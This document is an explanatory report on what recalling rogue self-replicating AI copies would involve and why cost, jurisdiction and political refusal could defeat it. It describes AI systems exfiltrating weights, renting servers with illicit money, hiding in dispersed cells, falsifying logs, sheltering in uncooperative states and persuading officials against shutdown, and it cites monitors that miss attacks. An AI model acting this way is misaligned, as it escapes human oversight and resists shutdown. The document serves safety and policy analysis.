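# Cost, jurisdiction and political will as limits on shutting down rogue AI copies

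## What recalling rogue AI copies would involve

A rogue copy is a running instance of an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorised operator. It might run on a server rented with stolen money or on a computer it has broken into. Recall means finding a system's rogue copies, stopping them, and confirming that none can restart. The term comes from consumer goods, but recalling rogue copies is harder than recalling cars because nobody keeps a register of the copies, whereas a carmaker knows how many cars it built and who bought most of them.

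People might be unable to stop rogue AI copies, or they might be able to but fail to do so because the shutdown would cost too much, the computers were outside their jurisdiction, or nobody with the authority to act chose to. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what steps a recall involves and who has to carry out each one. The problem is still hypothetical, since as of December 2026 nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue copy, meaning one that keeps itself running and finds its own computers without human help.

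### What a copy needs to run

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. To run, a copy needs those weights, chips with enough memory to hold them, and electricity. It also needs a network connection to affect anything beyond its own machine, and if it rents its servers, it needs money and an account in somebody's name. A running copy ends when its chips stop. Weights stored on a disk are a file that does nothing until someone or something loads it.

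Switching off a machine therefore stops the running copy but may leave its weights file behind. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that a self-spreading model could carry its weights from machine to machine or download them again from a public site. If anyone can download a model's weights, no recall could remove every file, so the realistic aim is to stop the running copies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis likewise say in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) that once powerful weights leak to the public or malicious actors, preventing their use becomes very hard.

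Some rogue systems might not hold any model weights. *Personality self replicators*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers programs that carry only a prompt and some tools and send their requests to a company's leading model. The company can stop such a program by closing its account, which makes it easier to stop in that respect. But the program can switch to another company's model almost as easily as it can change its prompt.

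Memory is the tightest constraint on copies that carry their weights. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. No television box can hold that much. Anthropic's researchers got a much smaller model running across fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that rate, a 500-token paragraph takes about 21 minutes.

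### How close present systems are

Laboratory tests have covered most parts of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of 201 test tasks, divides the problem into acquiring resources, getting the model's weights out, copying onto new computers, and staying on them (persistence). The British government's AI Security Institute found that the models of that time did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

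Later experiments went further, but under arranged conditions. In May 2026 Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported on tests in which models broke into web applications, stole credentials, transferred their own files and started a new server that could continue the attack. The researchers had told the models to replicate and pointed them at machines built to be vulnerable. In October, Zhou and Freeman's network test used eight simulated Android devices with an unprotected maintenance port. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four trials out of five and seven in the other, but Tom's Hardware noted that it ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each device. Models capable of spreading this way are still too large to run on cheap hardware. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the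 end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take this. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" (Geo News, *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down*, 2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider and described its likelihood as "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

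The memory limit matters less for copies on rented data-centre servers, where the obstacle is getting and keeping an account. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed identity checks at cloud companies among the steps that models could not reliably pass. Its test results came from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so that finding may already be out of date. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, fairly summarises the situation in October, when AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but full escape remained "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

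### The six steps of a recall

Suppose a rogue system has twenty known copies. Twelve run in a large American cloud, and five run with small European hosting companies. Two run with a host that ignores complaints as a matter of business (bulletproof hosting), and the last runs in a data centre in a state that will not cooperate. Each kind of location calls for a different person to act.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) arranges the response to a loss-of-control incident in the sequence that computer-security teams use: detection, verification that the incident is real, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. This sequence combines the decision to shut something down with the act of doing it. If we separate the two and leave out recovery, there are six steps: detect, attribute, locate, order, execute and verify.

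The first to notice something wrong may be the developer, a cloud company's abuse team, a security firm or the victim of a break-in. Developers are best placed to notice while the system is still on their own machines. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an automated monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Such monitoring has gaps even on the developer's own machines. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times against 40 simulated attacks, and it caught eight of them in every run and missed 20 in every run. Once a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer cannot read its reasoning, and detection depends on cruder signs such as odd traffic, unpaid bills and stolen passwords.

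To attribute an attack, investigators must work out whether an AI system is responsible, which one, and whether a person is directing it. They need both the victim's logs and the developer's records. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on the 16th and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on the 21st, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Officials may also suspect an AI when none is involved. In November the American homeland security secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence lay behind outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the aviation regulator. Investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. A government that had ordered shutdowns based on that theory would have shut down the wrong machines.

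Investigators locate the copies by tracing network addresses to hosts, which trace them to particular machines. Barnett and colleagues observe that authorities must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. They judge that tracking shipments from chip makers and distributors faces no technological hurdle, but that chips that report their own location do not yet have working prototypes. They rate the monitoring of consumer computers, which would include television boxes running copies, as equally undeveloped.

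Someone must then order the shutdown. A cloud company can do so on its own authority by enforcing its terms of service. Otherwise the order has to come from a court, the police, a regulator or a minister, and it binds only people within that body's jurisdiction. Whoever gives the order is also responsible for any harm the shutdown does to people and services unconnected to the rogue copies. Powering down a hijacked machine that also runs a hospital's appointment system is therefore a harder decision than closing an account that a rogue copy opened for itself, which harms nobody else.

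To carry out the order, someone has to cut the machine's power, wipe it or disconnect it, and that person usually works for the host. Axios notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many and can't be shut off at a single point. For the twenty copies, authority and control are divided as follows.

| Copies | Who can switch them off | What remains if they do not |
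|---|---|---|
| Twelve, large American cloud | The cloud company | An order from an American court or agency |
| Five, small European hosts | Each hosting company | Police and courts in each host's country |
| Two, host that ignores complaints | The host | Seizure by local police; disconnection by the firms that carry the host's traffic |
| One, uncooperative state | The data centre's operator or that state's authorities | Disconnection from outside, or action without the state's consent |

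Disconnecting a rogue copy isolates it without ending it, and the copy can resume its activity when the connection returns. Gruetzemacher accepts survival in isolation as a temporary state, but warns that lifting containment before removing the threat would bring back the original danger.

The last step is verification, which the developer, the hosts and outside investigators have to share. They must check that the machines are clean and that no stored weights are set to load again. They must also consider whether there were more than twenty copies, since twenty is only the number found. Gruetzemacher suggests that there may be dormant clones on scattered devices. A clone that is not running sends no traffic and would not look odd to a host.

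Detecting, attributing, locating and verifying are mainly technical tasks, which better tools and more skilled people can improve. Ordering and executing depend on authority, cost and consent. This division is rough, because the technical tasks can also require consent. A host that ignores complaints will not hand over its customer records either, which hampers the search, and nobody can inspect a data centre in an uncooperative state without permission.

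Delay at any step makes a recall harder, because the copies may be multiplying. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to double in number over a period of days. If that period is three days, for illustration, and copies on servers spread at the same rate and always find room, twenty copies become 160 in nine days. A recall that stops the seventeen in the American cloud and with the European hosts leaves three, which grow back to twenty in roughly eight days (log₂(20/3), or about 2.7, doublings). A single survivor would take about thirteen days. The total falls only if the recall removes more than half of the copies in existence at the end of each doubling period.

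### Three ways a recall can fail

A recall may be impossible because investigators never find one of the copies, or because the weights have spread to too many unlisted devices for any effort to reach them all. Barnett and colleagues have such failures in mind when they warn that, without preparation, halting dangerous AI will be difficult "even if there is will to do so".

A recall may instead be possible only by causing great damage. If the cloud company cannot tell which of its machines the twelve copies have infected, it might have to shut down a whole region, cutting off every customer there. The most extreme response on Gruetzemacher's scale is to shut down power supply and industrial production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse.

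A recall can also fail because the people who could carry it out refuse or act too late. The operator in the uncooperative state could shut down the twentieth copy with one command, at almost no expense, but does not. This kind of spread is irreversible in practice because the people able to undo it will not.

The most widely used definition of loss of control covers the first two failures but leaves out the third. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term where AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition depends on how hard it is to regain control, not on whether anyone agrees to do it. Read strictly, it excludes the twentieth copy, which somebody could stop cheaply.

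Counting a state's lost advantage or loss of face as a cost of ordering a shutdown hides a practical difference. Better backup systems lower the cost of an outage, but they don't make an unwilling government cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research aims, has looser wording that fits refusal better. It describes AI systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and a path that depends on an unwilling government is not clear. Gruetzemacher, who bases his scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible, comes closest to naming refusal when he lists among accidental losses of control the case where people depend on AI systems and are "unable to collectively decide to shut them off".

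The three failures can also lead to one another. High cost gives officials a reason to refuse a shutdown, and Gruetzemacher argues that they are more likely to authorise one if they expect the harm it does to be manageable. Delay can make a low-cost recall impossible. If twenty copies doubled every three days and found enough machines to run on, there would be about 20,000 after a month. Investigators who then reported that no recall was feasible would be right, although the obstacle a month earlier was that officials had not decided to act.

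## The case that shutdown would be refused or come too late

Several writers expect that people who could stop rogue copies would refuse to do so or would act too late. Their points combine into an argument with five premises:

1. Stopping dispersed copies means switching off systems that other people depend on.
2. The cost of doing so is certain and immediate, while the threat is uncertain.
3. The people who hold the switch would bear much of the cost.
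4. Some copies run outside any jurisdiction that is willing to act.
5. The copies spread while people deliberate.

On this view, the spread of rogue copies is irreversible in practice, even if not everyone refuses to shut them down. Copies in a state unwilling to act would survive even if American companies and courts acted promptly, and if every government eventually agreed, there might by then be too many copies to trace.

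### Why the holders of the switch would hesitate

How much a shutdown harms bystanders depends on where the copies are. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a data centre where many companies rent space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and sends the firm falsified logs. Cutting the building's power would stop the agent but also shut down every other tenant's machines. The first premise holds only for copies that are hard to separate from ordinary users, not for those that rent their own accounts.

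The cost of a shutdown is also easier to see than its benefit. Suppose closing a cloud region would cost $1 billion, and the copies there have a one-in-ten chance of doing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so closing the region is the better choice. Yet nine times out of ten, the official who ordered it would have spent $1 billion to prevent damage that was never going to happen. Steve Newman, a software engineer, makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger in his late-2023 essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* NASA launched Challenger in January 1986 despite warnings about the cold, and everyone aboard died. If NASA had postponed the launch, no explosion would have proved the warnings right.

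Uncertainty can also push people towards action. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Officials, former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. But they were reacting to deaths that had already happened in the scenario, and an outage in the game had no real consequences for them.

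Real decision-makers would have more to lose. Newman notes that a shutdown hurts particular people, such as shareholders, employees and customers, while everyone on Earth shares the benefit of avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that anyone who relies on a system has some incentive to resist its removal. It predicts that emotional dependence on AI systems will cause perhaps as much resistance as economic dependence.

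Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think AI companies have already shown reluctance to shut models down. They write in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the book's online resources, that companies saw models planning to steal their own weights and kept the models online. The companies dismissed each case, saying, for example, that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those reasons may have been sound, so the episodes are evidence of reluctance but not necessarily of bad judgement.

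A developer that would have to withdraw a product it sells has the strongest conflict of interest. A company that only hosts a rogue copy has less at stake, because closing one account loses it one customer's fees.

### Refuge and delay

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human system to conceal its plans until it could escape. They write that by the time its operators noticed, it might have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state" or found other computers that people would not turn off. A copy with such a protector would not need to hide, since other governments could know where it was and still be unable to stop it. Gruetzemacher observes that dealing with a system entrenched across borders requires either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty.

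This argument assumes a system that can plan an escape and bargain with a government, abilities well beyond those shown in the 2026 break-ins. The government would also need a motive, such as an advantage over its rivals, and confidence that it could control the system. The government could also change its mind at any time and cut the copy's power. Still, a temporary haven can defeat a recall if it lasts long enough for the copy to spread elsewhere.

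A copy might also run on hardware whose owner doesn't know what it is. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, imagines an AI system running on another company's hardware. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he says, because the system pays for itself or the people paying don't know it is there. That overstates the difficulty, because the hardware's owner could still turn the system off after learning what it was.

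Newman illustrates the danger of delay with a story about Ta, a fictional agent that skims a customer's profits to rent servers for more copies of itself. Engineers at the company that made Ta recommend shutting it down, but thousands of businesses depend on it, and the board asks for 24 hours to gather clearer evidence. The request is reasonable, but it gives Ta the time it needs. After noticing that some of its servers are gone, Ta starts moving its shared knowledge base to clouds outside the company's control.

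Some of the delay occurs before anyone considers a shutdown. In the Hugging Face case, IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI detected unusual activity three days after the victim had disclosed the break-in. At the doubling rate assumed earlier, twenty copies would have become forty in that time.

Automation could remove the delay caused by human deliberation in some cases. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but these would not reach a copy on a server that OpenAI does not control. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental losses of control. Against a system that actively resists, he recommends escalation that people deliberately authorise, so there would still be a delay that the system could exploit.

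### How well Newman's examples fit

In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I moon rocket on the launch pad as a hurricane formed, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission significantly. Managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast winds were tolerable. By the time the danger was undeniable, it was too late to move the rocket. Newman's example fits the fifth premise well, because the managers waited for better evidence until they could no longer act. It fits the other premises less well, because NASA could have moved the rocket without asking other countries to act, and nothing NASA did could affect the hurricane. The rocket also survived and launched later that month. Delay often turns out well, which makes people more willing to delay again.

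The evacuation of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 is a closer match, because the order would disrupt a whole city and the mayor, Ray Nagin, would have to answer for it. Newman writes that Nagin resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before the storm arrived. More than 70,000 people were unable to leave, and hundreds died. But Nagin did give the order, so this is an example of delay, not lasting refusal. Also, a late evacuation still protects each person who gets out, whereas a late recall that stops most of the copies can leave some that replicate and restore their numbers.

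Newman also imagines an OpenAI engineer discovering that GPT-4, the company's leading model in 2023, is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have to turn off ChatGPT, the separate services that gave other companies GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and a forthcoming service for customised versions. These might run on dozens of systems in data centres around the world. Microsoft would have to turn off its own GPT-4 services too, and both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had catalogued.

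This account shows how many products can depend on one model, but it describes authorised copies of a model that has not yet escaped. Taking ChatGPT offline does not stop rogue copies that are already running elsewhere. It helps only if the rogue system relies on OpenAI's servers, or if OpenAI cannot tell which of its own instances are misbehaving. Dependence on AI products therefore raises the cost of preventing an escape more than the cost of recalling copies afterwards.

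Newman's main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. Senior employees had been about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure would have ended the sale. One reader replied that the board had support at first and lost it only when people realised that it had no real reason for the dismissal. If the reader is right, a shutdown based on clear evidence of danger might survive similar pressure.

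Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a partial counterexample. Microsoft switched it off in 2016, 16 hours after release, because users had manipulated it into producing objectionable content. But Tay was an experiment, so few people would have missed it. Newman mentions it because Microsoft accidentally put it back online a week later, which was a mistake rather than a sign that Microsoft was unwilling to keep it off.

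### Three kinds of refusal

An official may decline to order a shutdown because they believe it would do more harm than good, which is a reasoned refusal. A refusal is self-interested when someone accepts that the shutdown would do more good than harm but wants to protect their own company, career or country. In a procedural failure, people want the shutdown but nobody has the authority or an agreed procedure to order it in time.

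Refusing to shut down the internet can be the better choice, even though it leaves the rogue copies running. In a 2025 analysis for RAND, Michael Vermeer considered global measures against a rogue AI, including an internet shutdown, and concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution. A shutdown would severely disrupt essential services, and it probably would not work fully because the network is redundant and spread around the world.

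If every refusal were of that sort, the spread might be permanent, but ordering a shutdown would only make things worse. Refusal is the problem only if self-interested refusals or procedural failures are common, or if the officials who give reasons are mistaken. One likely mistake is to compare a shutdown today with no shutdown at all. If the copies are multiplying, the alternative may be a much larger shutdown next month, and an official who overlooks this will refuse too often.

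The evidence for self-interested refusal is indirect, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to recall a self-sustaining rogue copy. There is better evidence of procedural failure. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, players wanted to shut down systems that the attack might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it and wanted to know which systems to target and what the side effects would be. They thought isolating possibly compromised data centres was worth doing whoever was responsible, but other choices depended on who had launched the attack. If it was China, players thought the United States should prepare for conflict, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks.

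Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut the power to an escaped AI system both lawfully and quickly. Britain has rejected a proposal for a kill switch power, which would let the government legally order an AI system or data centre shut down. Colgan and colleagues note that people might quickly disregard legal and organisational obstacles in a civilisational emergency. These obstacles therefore matter most for a moderately dangerous system, whose copies may still be few enough to shut down cheaply.

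A capable system could also cause the refusal. Colgan and colleagues warn that it might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or falsify the monitoring data so that nobody concludes anything is wrong. An official who refused because of false data would have reasons for refusing but would be mistaken.

### From refusal to irreversibility

Officials who refuse to order a recall today might order one later, so a correct prediction that they will refuse does not establish that the spread is irreversible. They refuse when a recall would cost more than they are willing to accept, and both the cost and the limit they accept can change over time. The spread is irreversible in practice only if the cost stays above that limit for as long as a recall remains possible.

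The cost of a recall rises as the copies multiply, but officials will accept a higher cost as the damage becomes visible. Once the copies run out of suitable machines, the cost may level off while the damage continues to mount. In that case officials would probably agree to a recall eventually, but by then it might no longer be technically possible.

The Covid pandemic followed a similar course. Newman argues that if governments had imposed a lockdown severe enough to stamp out the disease in early 2020, people would have criticised it as excessive. Many governments imposed severe lockdowns within months anyway, but by then the virus had spread too widely to eliminate.

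A state that shelters copies might refuse shutdown for much longer. That would keep some copies alive, but it would not by itself let them spread without limit, because other countries could keep removing the copies that reached them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that evidence for one step in a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole route. The start of a failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic way to recover each need their own explanation. The five premises explain why a first attempt at recall might fail, but not why every later attempt would fail too.

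### Whether to treat refusal as fixed

People who refuse to order a shutdown could choose otherwise. A government deciding today whether to permit a powerful model's release must therefore decide how to factor in a prediction that it would later refuse to recall the model. Moral philosophers discuss this kind of problem in the dispute between actualism and possibilism.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. A student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't review it, the student gets no offer. She could review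 it, but if she agreed, she would put it off and never do it.

Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she should decline, because of what would actually happen if she agreed. Jackson and Pargetter (1986) defended the actualist answer in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. They evaluate options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them", in a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009).

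The government's decision can have the same structure. Its best option is to permit the release and recall the copies if they go rogue, its second best is to forbid the release, and its worst is to permit the release and then refuse a recall. If it would in fact refuse, the decision meets the conditions in PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* for a case where actualists and possibilists disagree. Actualists would tell the government to forbid the release, and possibilists would tell it to permit the release and carry out the recall.

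If the government permitted the release, as possibilists advise, it would bring about the worst outcome, because it won't recall. Possibilists reply that its unconditional duty is to permit and recall, but if it won't recall, it has a conditional duty to forbid. Critics of actualism say the view lets people off too easily, since the government can use its own unwillingness as an excuse. On Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, the government ought to forbid the release, but it also ought to permit and recall, because that combination is better than forbidding. It cannot do both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such conflicting duties as a problem for their view.

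The dispute is about what a government or company should do with a prediction about its own future choices. The possibilist Michael Zimmerman says that what matters is what one can control, and no government controls what another government will do about a data centre on its own territory. Both sides can therefore treat a haven's refusal as a fact to plan around.

Actualists care about what an agent would do in fully described circumstances, and adding a detail can change what the agent would do. So even an actualist should ask what a predicted refusal depends on. A government might refuse a recall if it had no plan but allow one if it had already given the decision to someone independent. Newman proposes this, comparing the role to that of the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a failing rocket. He also wants clear criteria and rehearsals, though he thinks shutdown would remain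 an "extremely questionable safety plan" even with them.

There may also be no settled fact about what officials would do. *Probabilism*, a philosophy paper, offers a third position for an open future, in which free choices are not yet settled. In practice, a forecast of refusal is also a probability. Suppose the copies are certain to go rogue, and that permitting their release and then recalling them is worth 10, forbidding the release is worth 0, and permitting it and then refusing to recall them is worth −90. If p is the probability that the government orders a recall, permitting the release is worth 10p − 90(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. With an even chance of ordering a recall, the government should forbid the release. If preparation raised p to 0.95, permitting it would be better, provided that the recall would work once ordered.

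## Two opposing views: shutdown would be ordered, or it would fail for technical reasons first

According to the refusal argument, people could shut down rogue copies, at least early on, but would not order a shutdown in time. Two other views each contradict part of this. On the optimistic view, companies and governments would order a shutdown, and it would mostly work. On the technical view, their willingness hardly matters, because investigators could not find the copies.

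The two sides argued in 2024 in the replies to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's post *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), on the AI Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong. Segerie was worried about AI systems that could copy themselves, earn enough to cover their costs and adapt to attempts to stop them. He warned that the world was approaching a point of no return and called for a nonproliferation treaty. If a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and a copy can earn that much without interruption, it can pay for its own hardware and put any surplus towards the next copy. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off eventually, but thought they might persist like an endemic virus.

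### The case that governments would act and mostly succeed

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied that rogue copies would have to operate at the fringes of society while people kept trying to detect and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories' models, with far less computing power. He accepted that a superintelligent system could do all of this, so his argument covers only systems of roughly human ability or slightly above.

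The most capable models need data-centre chips, and the owners of those chips have good reason to guard them because every spare hour can be rented out. An owner who discovered that a rogue system had taken over a data centre could turn it off, wipe the machines and restart them. A system that took only 1% of the capacity would be harder to notice, but it could also do less. This holds only if owners are watching, and OpenAI, for example, was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face.

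But a capable model might not need a whole data centre. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought it could be quite difficult to stop people buying or renting servers with eight H100s, which are common data-centre chips. He guessed that a model's weights might take up 5 terabytes. Each server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so a copy would need about eight servers. The servers could share the work over an ordinary data-centre connection, because each would hold some of the model's layers and pass on only a small intermediate result for each token.

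Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, roughly calculated how a 10-terabyte model would run on 20 servers. Each intermediate result would be about 32 kilobytes, so a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry at most 30,000 tokens per second. At half that rate, the chips would run at 20–25% of their capacity. Wijk called this borderline but probably workable, and warned that a slower connection or a different model design could make it much less efficient. Twenty servers would fit in an office building, but at full load they would draw around 200 kilowatts, which the landlord or the electricity company might notice.

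Ngo thought that the more work the copies did, the easier they would be to detect, and that copies spending millions of dollars on computing would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities would have many ways to catch. Some evidence from inside AI companies supports this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that early that year agents could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active company investigation or keep it running against a high-priority shutdown effort. However, METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

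Ngo thought it would be hard to stop copies from earning money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. Épiphanie Gedeon, who worked with Segerie on the subject, thought that requiring every computing provider to check its customers' identities was feasible and would greatly slow a replicator early on. Barnett and colleagues would extend these checks to online financial services and websites where people hire freelancers. In 2024 the checks had obvious gaps. One participant in the exchange had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without showing any identification.

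Payment controls can help even if some copies evade them. If copies double every three days, investigators must remove about 21% of them each day to stop their number rising. If the controls slowed doubling to once every 30 days, removing 2.3% a day would be enough.

Competition might also limit the growth of rogue copies. Another participant argued that companies running AI services under human control would push the price of AI labour down to the cost of the computing it uses, leaving rogue copies no surplus to spend on replication. But the argument doesn't apply to a copy that steals its computing or gets its money from fraud, because it doesn't depend on selling services at the market price.

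The optimistic view also depends on governments wanting a shutdown, and its supporters expect visible harm to persuade governments to act. Even Segerie thought that people could stop early, unsophisticated replicators if these disrupted society enough, although he was very unsure how strongly society would respond. Barnett and colleagues write that an emergency may, unfortunately, be necessary before governments take dangerous AI seriously enough. One of their plans, Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that leaders do little until substantial harm has occurred. Governments would then deal with the emergency before setting up worldwide monitoring of computing.

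Segerie replied to Ngo that people might not react at all, because most AI development is beneficial and rules against rogue copies would hinder the rest of the industry. Another participant put the chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs at around 60%. Waiting for visible harm also works poorly against copies that do little damage while they spread. If a copy quietly pays for its servers with small frauds, no government has a reason to accept a costly shutdown, and the copy may have many successors by the time a government accepts one.

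Ngo was also optimistic about cooperation between countries. He compared worrying about rogue replicators to worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to invent something far more destructive than nuclear weapons. If the two powers had the will to end their race, China could also put pressure on North Korea. He argued that a world able to pause AI development could likewise easily restrict rogue copies.

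Greenblatt thought this was likely, at perhaps 60%, but not likely enough to be reassuring. Cutting off rogue agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing down AI companies, which have known owners and addresses. He estimated that having quite powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. He also suspected that a full defence might require measures so extreme that organisations would refuse to take them, and the recall would fail for that reason.

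Ngo argues that rogue copies would remain a minor problem compared with the millions of AI systems that people deploy deliberately, including in sensitive work. That could be true even if some copies kept running for years, so his argument does not show that the copies would be recalled.

### The case that investigators could not find the copies

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, METR described rogue AI copies that would earn revenue, use it to acquire computing power, and spread that computing across hidden clusters. METR judged that authorities would find it impractical to shut down such a population. The authors disagreed about how large it was likely to become.

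The forecast described abilities well beyond those of models at the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the estimated threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that pace continued, models would reach tasks of two working weeks (80 hours) around spring 2027, after about five doublings. But success on software tasks does not show that a model can keep a criminal enterprise hidden from the police.

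Wijk, who co-wrote METR's threat model, explained in the 2024 exchange how copies with money might hide. They could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, order chips through intermediaries, or set up sham AI companies. Some data-centre operators would rent them space without asking many questions, and if the world closed off that option, they could install servers in ordinary office buildings. If the United States and its allies confiscated gaming graphics cards, other countries might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI researchers frustrated by the restrictions.

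He also imagined the copies organising themselves into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements. If there were 100 cells and investigators had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, they would find about 95 on average, but would have only a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. Even with a 99% chance for each cell, the chance of finding them all would be only 37%.

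Those figures assume that the cells are independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model. Such copies would tend to choose similar hosts and make similar mistakes, so a method that exposed one cell might expose most of the others. Wijk's scenario requires each cell to be skilled enough to devise arrangements that differ from the others'. He noted that if tests showed a model lacked the skill to avoid being easily shut down, that would be fairly strong evidence that it could not pose a threat as an independent rogue agent.

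Wijk and Ngo disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Wijk claimed that roughly human-level copies might be hard to eliminate completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He did not claim that rogue AIs would obtain even 5% of the world's graphics processors. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply, and that their position would worsen as companies handled new chips more carefully. Wijk and Ngo could both be right if governments kept the number of copies low but never brought it to zero.

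Segerie doubted that the number of rogue copies would stay low. He argued that even restarting every cloud provider's machines would not get rid of a well-adapted replicator, because it could lie dormant on personal computers or someone could download and relaunch it. The number of copies may stay low if providers check their customers and security firms recognise the replicator's methods. Governments would then have to keep up those defences indefinitely, as they do against an endemic disease.

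Barnett and colleagues help to settle part of the disagreement by distinguishing copies in data centres from copies on personal computers. If a rogue system has reached only a few data centres, investigators can easily find it, perhaps from its network address, and shutting it down is relatively straightforward. Barnett's team also sees no technological hurdle to installing controls at data centres, such as kill switches for chips. But if many copies run on consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers, tracking them down could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Tools that recognise AI-written text might help to locate some of them.

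For copies spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic-pulse weapons, and using pervasive cyber weapons. They do not know whether even these would work. A government willing to do almost anything might still fail, which strongly supports the technical view, but only for models small enough to run on personal computers. The most capable models of 2026 are too large, though small models may catch up if they keep improving as Zhou and Freeman project.

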